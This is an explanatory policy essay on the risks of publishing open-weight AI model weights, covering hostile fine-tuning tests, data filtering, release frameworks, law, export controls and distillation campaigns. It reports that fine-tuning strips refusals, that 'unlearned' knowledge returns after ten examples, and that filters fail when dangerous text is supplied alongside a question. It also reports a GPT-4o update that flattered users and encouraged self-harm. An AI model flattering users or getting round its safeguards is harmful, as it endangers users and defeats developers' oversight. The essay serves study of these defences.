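Many of these benefits don't require giving the weights to everyone. A provider can let customers fine-tune a hosted model, give approved researchers full access to its internals, or license the weights to a hospital under contract. But a licence doesn't make a country independent of the company that granted it, or spread power more widely, because the company can withdraw it. Those two benefits depend on release being irreversible, which is what opponents fear most.

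### The case against release

A published model is available to every kind of user. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Thoroughly modifying a very large model takes at least a professional team. But any such team can publish the result for everyone else to use, and people have already published thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

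The developer can also no longer monitor users or ban attackers. It can't ensure that the model labels its output as AI-generated either, because users can switch off or remove the label. Licence terms are little help. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

A developer can't undo an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

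Irreversibility gives a developer a reason to wait even when release looks worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit if it proves safe and 100 units of harm if it turns out to have a dangerous ability, and that the chance of such an ability is 5%. The expected value of publishing now is:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose the developer first offers the model as a hosted service for three months. The delay costs one unit of benefit, and if the dangerous ability exists, the developer discovers it four times in five and keeps the weights private. The expected value rises to:

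0.95 × 9 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.55

If the delay reduced the benefit by five units instead of one, the result would be 3.75, and publishing at once would be better. So the argument for waiting depends on how much the developer would learn and how much users would lose in the meantime.

### Abilities that appear after release

A model can gain abilities after its weights are published. For example, people trained Llama 3 405B to reason at length after its release. Better tools or more time to work on each problem can also add abilities.

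A more recent example comes from Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. According to Z.ai's description of the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Z.ai says this ability grew faster than the company expected.

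Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had much of what Z.ai used to make GLM-5.3. They lacked Z.ai's training data and expertise, and most lacked its computing power, so few could have produced the same result in August. But training methods spread and get cheaper, and an assessment of only the published version of GLM-5.2 would have missed what further training could produce.

An old model can also become less dangerous, for example when software companies repair the flaws it can find. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may therefore be safe to publish later. A developer that has kept its weights private can respond if the model becomes more or less dangerous, while one that has published them can only warn people.

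### A different test for each threat model

| | Test for deliberate misuse | Test for diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| How testers modify the model | As a skilled attacker would, to make it as dangerous as possible | As customers would, by fine-tuning it on harmless data, compressing it or merging it |
| What they measure | The most help it can give with dangerous tasks | How often it misbehaves in ordinary work, and whether it still refuses harmful requests |
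| What they compare it with | Other help an attacker could get | The unmodified model, and whatever customers would otherwise use |
| What would argue against release | Much more dangerous help than attackers can already get | A sharp rise in failures after common modifications |
| What should follow a release | New tests when people find better methods | Tracking of derivatives, and warnings about faults |

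#### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers imagined an attacker with technical experts, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

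The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and lost no general ability. It did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point better on the fourth. On outside biology tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

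Among the open-weight models compared, the modified gpt-oss generally did best, but on most tests at least one existing model already scored at or near the level of the version that OpenAI planned to publish. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological help available but wouldn't greatly increase it.

Extra training in hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

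The researchers probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open-weight models, because they didn't give those models the same extra training. They also used fairly simple software tools and limited training data, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was evaluating its own product. The result reflects the methods available in August 2025, but people will keep using the model with later methods.

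Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such a test for Inkling. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more uplift on weapons or hacking tasks than existing open-weight models. The test was apparently milder than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training the versions to comply but not training them to get better at the dangerous tasks. It also gives no scores.

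#### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Governments have begun to test open-weight models too. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

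One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

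A low success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. At 10% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, failed attempts might alert defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. Removing its refusals would therefore probably add little to its hacking ability, but further training might add a lot, as it did for GLM-5.3. The institutes reported no tests of a fine-tuned version. They called their results preliminary, and they tested only hacking, not biology or mistakes in routine office work.

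The Kimi K3 results appeared four days before the weights were due to be published, early enough to inform a decision, whereas CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after its weights came out. The Kimi K3 results included no recommendation on whether to publish, and Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

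#### Testing what customers do to a model

The office manager would have learned little from either study, because she needed to know whether a compressed, fine-tuned version would handle an alarm properly. To test this, a developer would have to modify its model in common ways, give each version ordinary jobs and compare the results with the original's. The developer would also have to repeat each modification several times, because chance can greatly change how much a model's safeguards weaken.

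Such tests require many tasks when failures are rare. If testers see no failures in *n* tasks, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 10 million, they would need about 30 million tasks without a failure for each version of the model. A developer would probably use difficult scenarios in which failures are more common. If a scenario made failures 10,000 times as likely, 3,000 tasks would be enough, but someone would first have to establish the size of that increase.

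Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Thinking Machines reports tests of this kind, though other developers may run them. Thinking Machines had an outside organisation test Inkling for scheming and sabotage before its release, which is relevant to unintended behaviour, but doesn't report repeating those tests on modified versions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that harmless training in science or security could unintentionally make a model more dangerous, but they studied only deliberate attempts to do so.

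Tracking the models derived from a release is easier to start. Casper and colleagues describe methods that work out how models are related from their weights alone, which could help when an uploader hasn't named the parent model. A developer can also hide an identifying pattern in the weights. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat both methods with some effort. That is a serious problem with criminals but a smaller one with careless operators, who have no reason to disguise a model's origin. Distilled models could be harder to trace.

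### Defences built into the weights

A program that screens a model's requests and answers can help honest users, but anyone running the model privately can leave it out. So researchers have tried to build defences into the weights.

Some methods train a finished model to resist tampering or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Their inventors often report that the protection withstands thousands of examples of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred training steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. In one case they cite, fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

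#### Filtering the training data

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but remain good at everything else.

Their full filter worked in two stages:

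1. A program searched each document for words from a list of suspicious terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. A small AI model read the remaining documents and discarded those that it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the models. A stricter version skipped the second step and discarded every document the word search flagged, between 8% and 9% of those in the main stage of training. This version was simpler but also removed a lot of harmless biology.

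The filtered models did poorly on questions about the unwanted subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which is very roughly the length of 2,000 long books. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the usual defences could withstand.

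#### Where filtering fails

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied along with a question, as they might with text from a web search. Adding a second defence helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. An attacker would still have to find the right documents, which may be hard for a novice, but researchers haven't yet measured how much this slows attackers down.

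Resistance to fine-tuning is also relative, because Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing, but that is also uncertain. The experiment used small models, and a larger one might infer more from whatever text the filter misses.

Filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss's performance in biology. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. The researchers had expected gpt-oss to do worse. Halving some datasets is much milder than trying to remove a subject entirely, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got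 different results.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole technical fields and poorly on general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking is a hard case because much of the knowledge attackers use to break into a system also helps defenders protect it. Filtering does almost nothing to prevent accidents like the cancelled insulin orders.

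Even so, the *Singapore Consensus* on international research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It also calls for stronger defences in society because prevention alone won't be reliable once weights are public.

### Three proposals for deciding

#### Marginal-risk assessment

A marginal-risk assessment estimates how much a release would add to what people can already get. Reflection made this kind of assessment when it compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied partly on the same reasoning.

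The problem, as with Beam, is that small increases add up. If every developer may publish a model 5% more dangerous than the best one available, the fifteenth such release will be about twice as dangerous as the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

The answer also depends on which models an open model is compared with. The institutes found that Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models, but they tested those models with some safeguards switched off, and an attacker can't normally get them in that form. Their providers can also monitor how he uses them. For someone who wants to use a model privately, GLM-5.2 is a better comparison, and Kimi K3 beat it on both tests.

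To assess the risk from diffusion, a developer would have to predict how many people will use the model as well as how it behaves. A cheaper model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor can still cause more accidents if ten times as many firms install it. Thinking Machines' approach partly addresses this. The company calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capability "important but not sufficient" and also asks whether a release would make harmful abilities easier to use.

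#### Tiered release

Under tiered release, a developer widens access gradually and stops if it finds a problem. Özcan and colleagues would base each decision to widen access on demonstrated safety. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from their organisation, the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that more advanced models should face stricter conditions and that some weights might eventually go only to verified users.

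Thinking Machines describes possible stages for releasing a model. Defenders could first use the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses. Approved groups might then fine-tune it or study its internals, and the public could use a monitored version before anyone publishes the weights. The company stresses that publishing the weights isn't automatic, and admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

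Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of model weights before.

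Two weeks is enough time to find serious flaws in a model's safeguards and warn some software companies, but probably not enough for most of those companies' customers to install fixes. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use, which ended the restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

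#### The November 2026 framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues combines both ideas. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, which publishes strong open-weight models. Detailed safety proposals from such companies are unusual. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models, should stage or restrict access to yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models.

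To choose a zone, the developer considers what the model can do, who might use it and where, and how well society could withstand the harm. It has to judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after modifying it. The threshold for concern is lower for an open model than for a hosted one with the same abilities. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once hospitals and software companies have strengthened their defences.

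The framework covers part of the diffusion account, including the risks that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and that a flaw in a popular model can cause related failures in many products. It leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The argument that open release does make it worse rests mostly on reasoning about operators who take no precautions, so their reading of the evidence is defensible, though it is also convenient for a developer of open-weight models.

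| Proposal | What decides whether to publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal-risk assessment | How much the model adds to what people can already get | Small increases accumulate, and the choice of comparison can change the answer |
| Tiered release | What the developer learns at each stage of limited access | Most controls end once the weights are public |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | A combined judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences | No numerical thresholds, so two careful assessors could disagree |

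### What the law says

The European Union has the most detailed rules of the three largest jurisdictions. Its AI Act places lighter duties on developers who publish models under free and open licences, unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of openly licensed models that pose this risk must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code allows for the difficulty of monitoring a published model, and emphasises safeguards before release and clear information for later users.

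Under the EU rules, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk also becomes its "provider" and takes on legal duties. It isn't obvious how this applies to a model whose refusals have been removed. OpenAI found that removing them from gpt-oss left its general ability intact, so a regulator would probably have to argue that the systemic risk had changed.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. They deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, goes further in its AI safety governance framework, updated in September 2026. The committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, warn users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. These are recommendations,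 and Z.ai presented its two-week delay as its own decision.

The United States has no federal law specifically on publishing weights. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that a new government review of frontier models would exempt open-weight models made by American companies. The review was voluntary even for the models it covered, and the White House did not plan to publish its criteria. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because a government gains most from an early look at a model when its weights cannot be withdrawn after release.

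*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the American government treats Chinese models more strictly but hadn't banned them as of October 2026. It describes bans on government purchases, technical measures against distillation and support for American competitors.

A law requiring permission to publish model weights would also face a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. If courts decided that weights are speech, the government would find it much harder to defend requiring permission to publish them.

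## What controls on chips, accounts and weights can stop

A rule about publishing weights applies only when a model's weights are released. Governments can act earlier by limiting who gets the chips to train a model. Providers that keep their weights private can check who uses their models and guard the weights against theft. The value of each control depends on whom it has to stop.

### Training, copying and running a model

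Chips matter a great deal for training a frontier model and very little at other stages. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

| Stage | What it takes | What a limit on chips can do |
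|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10,000 to 100,000 chips | Prevent or delay it |
| Copying the weights | About one terabyte of storage for the largest open-weight models | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning a copy | From less than a dollar to a professional team's budget | Very little |
| Running a copy | A few chips for a very large model, a good laptop for a small one | Restrict how many large copies run at once |

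One terabyte fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, it takes a little over two hours to send.

Chip limits work mainly on models that don't exist yet. Barnett concludes that a government which might one day want to restrain AI must be able to stop a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained, because afterwards nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Containing the model would mean watching every small cluster able to run it. The plan Barnett considers would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they leave the factory. Tracking new chips is fairly practical because only a few factories make advanced ones. The plan would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, which would be far more intrusive and might involve interviewing researchers regularly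 about their work.

The would-be killer with the dying cultures and the office manager with the ordering model both use models that somebody else trained, and hers runs on one cheap machine. Limits on training can help in both cases, but only by preventing or delaying the development of models that would otherwise have reached them.

### How quickly a limit on training wears out

The computing needed for a given ability falls every year as developers improve their methods and data. If an ability costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it costs:

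*C* / *r*ᵗ

If the cost of training a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1.2 million in four years. The current rate is probably faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between two and fifty.

| Yearly fall | Cost after two years | Cost after four years | Time until it costs $1 million |
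|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $25 million | $6.3 million | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | $11 million | $1.2 million | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | $1 million | $10,000 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | $40,000 | $16 | 1.2 years |

The $16 figure is not credible because it assumes that a very high rate, estimated over a short period, continues for four years. The figures leave out salaries and the cost of collecting data, which would raise them, and cheaper hardware, which would lower them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would divide the four-year figures by another four.

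Even the tenfold rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because it comes from small sets of models whose training compute is often unknown. One published estimate may be up to nine times too high because it rests on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time.

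Epoch AI attributes many of the savings in computing to better training data, including data written by other models. In an early example, distillation produced a language model with 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the computing. Anyone who can query a strong model can make savings of this kind. Epoch AI also suggests that some of the measured savings came from a few inventions that work better in larger training runs. The main evidence for this comes from experiments on tiny models, but if it is right, a cap on large runs would slow some of the progress that makes the cap obsolete.

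A fixed legal threshold for training computing becomes less effective as training gets more efficient. Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that much AI governance assumes "Big Compute", a world where dangerous models need huge, visible data centres. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses the amount of training computing to help decide which models get stricter treatment. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a model that just reaches such a threshold today will have an equally capable successor in two years that uses one-hundredth as much. A regulator could lower the threshold a hundredfold to keep up, but would then have to examine many harmless projects too. Fine-tuning uses too little computing to reach any practical threshold, so these rules also miss most of the changes that turn a well-behaved model into a less-aligned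 one.

Running a model gets cheaper as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of getting the same score on a hard science test with open-weight models by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If the number of chips needed fell at that rate, in two years a job that now takes eight chips would fit on one.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

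Falling costs don't necessarily mean that everyone catches up. Pilz and colleagues treat the performance of a model as the result of two conversions. Money buys computing, and algorithms turn computing into performance:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ is how much computing a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ is how well algorithms use it. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less and more people can reach it (the access effect). A given amount of money also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect).

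Suppose that a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train now and that the cost falls tenfold a year. A leading laboratory that spends $1 billion gets the ability immediately. A company with $10 million gets it after two years, and a small group with $100,000 gets it after four. By then, $1 billion buys the laboratory training that would originally have cost $10 trillion. The laboratory has 10,000 times the small group's budget, so it may also discover the next dangerous ability first.

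For Pilz and colleagues, this is a reason to watch the largest developers closely and to use the years before an ability spreads. But three things can shorten that period or make it less useful:

- The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits were more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered.
- Some abilities favour attackers. A leader's superior model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.
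- Other people don't have to train their own model if the leader publishes its weights or a thief takes them. In the example, the small group would then get the dangerous ability at once instead of in four years.

### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 it relaxed its policy and then tightened it. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had presumed they would refuse licences for certain chips, but under the revision they would judge each application separately. Conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount that goes to American customers, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised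 remote users.

The main chip involved was Nvidia's H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The Chinese government had been restricting imports to make its companies less dependent on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment. So the immediate obstacle for those chips was Beijing's policy, not Washington's. Several large Chinese internet companies had nevertheless received about 10,000 H200s each, the lower of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model.

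A stricter American rule took effect two days after Nvidia's announcement. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop them from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

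- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is.
- Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

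"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. By Barnett's estimate, that is much too few to train a frontier model. But if one copy of a large model needs eight chips, a Chinese company could rent enough to run about 95 copies without reaching the limit. The limit fits the rule's stated aim, which Johnson quotes, of making it harder for such companies to train advanced models, but it does little to stop them from running models.

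The access effect gives a rough idea of how long such controls delay a rival. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites estimates that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3. If costs fall tenfold a year, a rival at that disadvantage needs about nine months to reach the leader's current level. The same article puts the actual lag of Chinese models at about seven months. The two figures may be close partly by luck, because a country's total computing is not the size of its largest training run. Still, on these assumptions, halving China's share would add only three or four months to the delay.

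Evasion would shorten any delay that chip controls cause. Just Security describes smuggling, front companies and engineers who physically carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had probably trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

Export controls work best against misuse when a hostile state wants to train its own models. They wouldn't have stopped the spies who used Claude in 2025, because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers. Their effect on the spread of less-aligned models is indirect but could be larger, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If the controls delay a model by six months, they also delay every model derived from it. The delay also affects careful firms that would have used the model well, and the controls don't affect open-weight models from American developers.

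### Checks on accounts

A provider of hosted models can check customers' identities, monitor their activity and limit what each customer can use. Identity checks would help most with users who claim to be researchers.

Checks can also push honest customers towards worse models. Suppose the invented provider with 10 million users, ten of whom intend mass harm, adds an identity check that stops eight of the ten and wrongly rejects one honest user in a thousand, or 10,000 people. If half of those rejected install the less-aligned derivative from the earlier diffusion calculation and each run 1,000 tasks a day, they cause about 164 more serious events a year than they would have with the original model. The eight attackers, each with an uplift of two percentage points, would have added an expected 0.16 successful attacks. The check therefore does more good than harm only if an attack is at least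 a thousand times as bad as one of those events. An attack may well be that much worse, but the calculation favours the check by assuming that none of the eight attackers downloads a model instead.

Monitoring doesn't turn honest customers away in the same way. How well it works depends on how much the wrongdoer has to do. In the best-documented recent test, companies that wanted to copy a model's abilities had to do a great deal.

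### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
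| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, replies on political subjects that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and use of tools |

The companies bought access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

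Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, a number a busy programmer might also reach. The pattern showed up only across accounts, in shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to particular employees. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

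The identity checks failed against companies with money and patience, but monitoring eventually detected them by their volume of requests. That success doesn't extend to a lone attacker, because someone who asks forty questions about cell cultures from one account sends far fewer requests than these companies did.

#### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

Anthropic presents the distillation campaigns as a danger to the public as well as to its business. It says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and then, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The second claim is a plausible prediction, because a student model learns only from the answers its maker collects, but Anthropic's account includes no test of any model trained on the 16 million exchanges.

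Some test results fit the prediction. In the joint British and American evaluation, the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 never stopped it from attempting a hacking task. Ubicloud found that Claude resisted attacks better than models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did. But neither result shows that distillation was the cause, since a company that never distilled anything could get the same results by doing less safety training. Just Security refers more generally to research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training.

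A proper test would train two copies of the same model, only one of them on Claude's answers, then give both the same safety training and compare what they refuse. The companies' own choices would still matter. DeepSeek apparently wanted its models to avoid certain political subjects, so it was willing to add some restrictions. That doesn't show whether it added restrictions on weapons, but anyone can investigate this once the weights are public.

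#### Do the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls?

Anthropic also claims that much of the rapid progress of Chinese models came from distilling American ones, so people are wrong to take it as proof that export controls don't work. It adds that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips, which makes the controls more useful.

The last step is open to question. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a training set of 10 trillion. Training on 32 billion tokens takes few chips by the standards of a frontier laboratory. Anthropic also describes the companies having Claude write or grade tasks for their models to practise on. Its argument is stronger for this use, because such practice can take a lot of computing. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were only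 about 1% of the total. A small number of well-chosen examples can change a model considerably, but these are unlikely to account for most of DeepSeek's progress.

Even writers who want the government to punish the companies admit that nobody knows how much distillation helped them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, notes that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and don't always improve it. Just Security agrees that outsiders can't easily measure the gain. It also discusses the charge that American laboratories are hypocritical, because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, perhaps breaking rules themselves. This charge weakens Anthropic's complaint about theft but doesn't affect whether the new models are safe.

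#### Sanctions on the companies

Both articles argue that bans on accounts cost the companies too little to change their behaviour. Just Security proposes three steps:

1. Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence, normally refused, for controlled American goods.
2. Create a sanctions programme that stops American cloud companies from renting them computing for AI training, and that can target the executives and resellers involved.
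3. If they continue, block all dealings with them, and threaten foreign firms that help them.

IAPS also suggests using the Entity List. It adds a proposal for common standards for detecting distillation, which would mostly help smaller providers that can't build their own detection systems.

Sanctions are hard to enforce. Just Security notes that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. China could also retaliate by cutting exports of rare earths, which American industry can't easily get elsewhere. Sanctions might persuade cautious American firms to avoid a sanctioned company's next model, but they would do very little to stop the spread of models already published, because they wouldn't change or remove existing copies.

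### Staged access and Project Glasswing

Staged access is the strictest form of account control, because the provider begins with a short list of approved users. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could make their software more secure. Anthropic later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

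It is uncertain how much defenders gained. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that the model was clearly better at turning software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The ability to produce working attacks is a good reason to keep such a model from attackers, but it helps defenders less, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. A working attack does help them decide which repairs are urgent.

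Defenders' exclusive access also lasted only about two months. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had longer before an attacker could get the same ability without safeguards, provided that nobody stole the weights and no other developer published an equally capable model.

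A staged launch could help with unintended behaviour too, if the provider records failures in the first group's ordinary work. Suppose that 150 organisations each give a model 1,000 tasks a day, and that it fails seriously once in 10 million tasks. In 60 days they would complete 9 million tasks and have about a 59% chance of seeing at least one serious failure. But a staged launch would not reveal faults that people introduce later by modifying the model.

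### Guarding the weights

Account controls depend on the provider keeping its weights private. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might steal the weights. A state would probably keep a stolen model for its own use, which increases the danger of misuse but hardly adds to diffusion. A thief who posts the weights online increases both, and the developer's security makes no difference after that.

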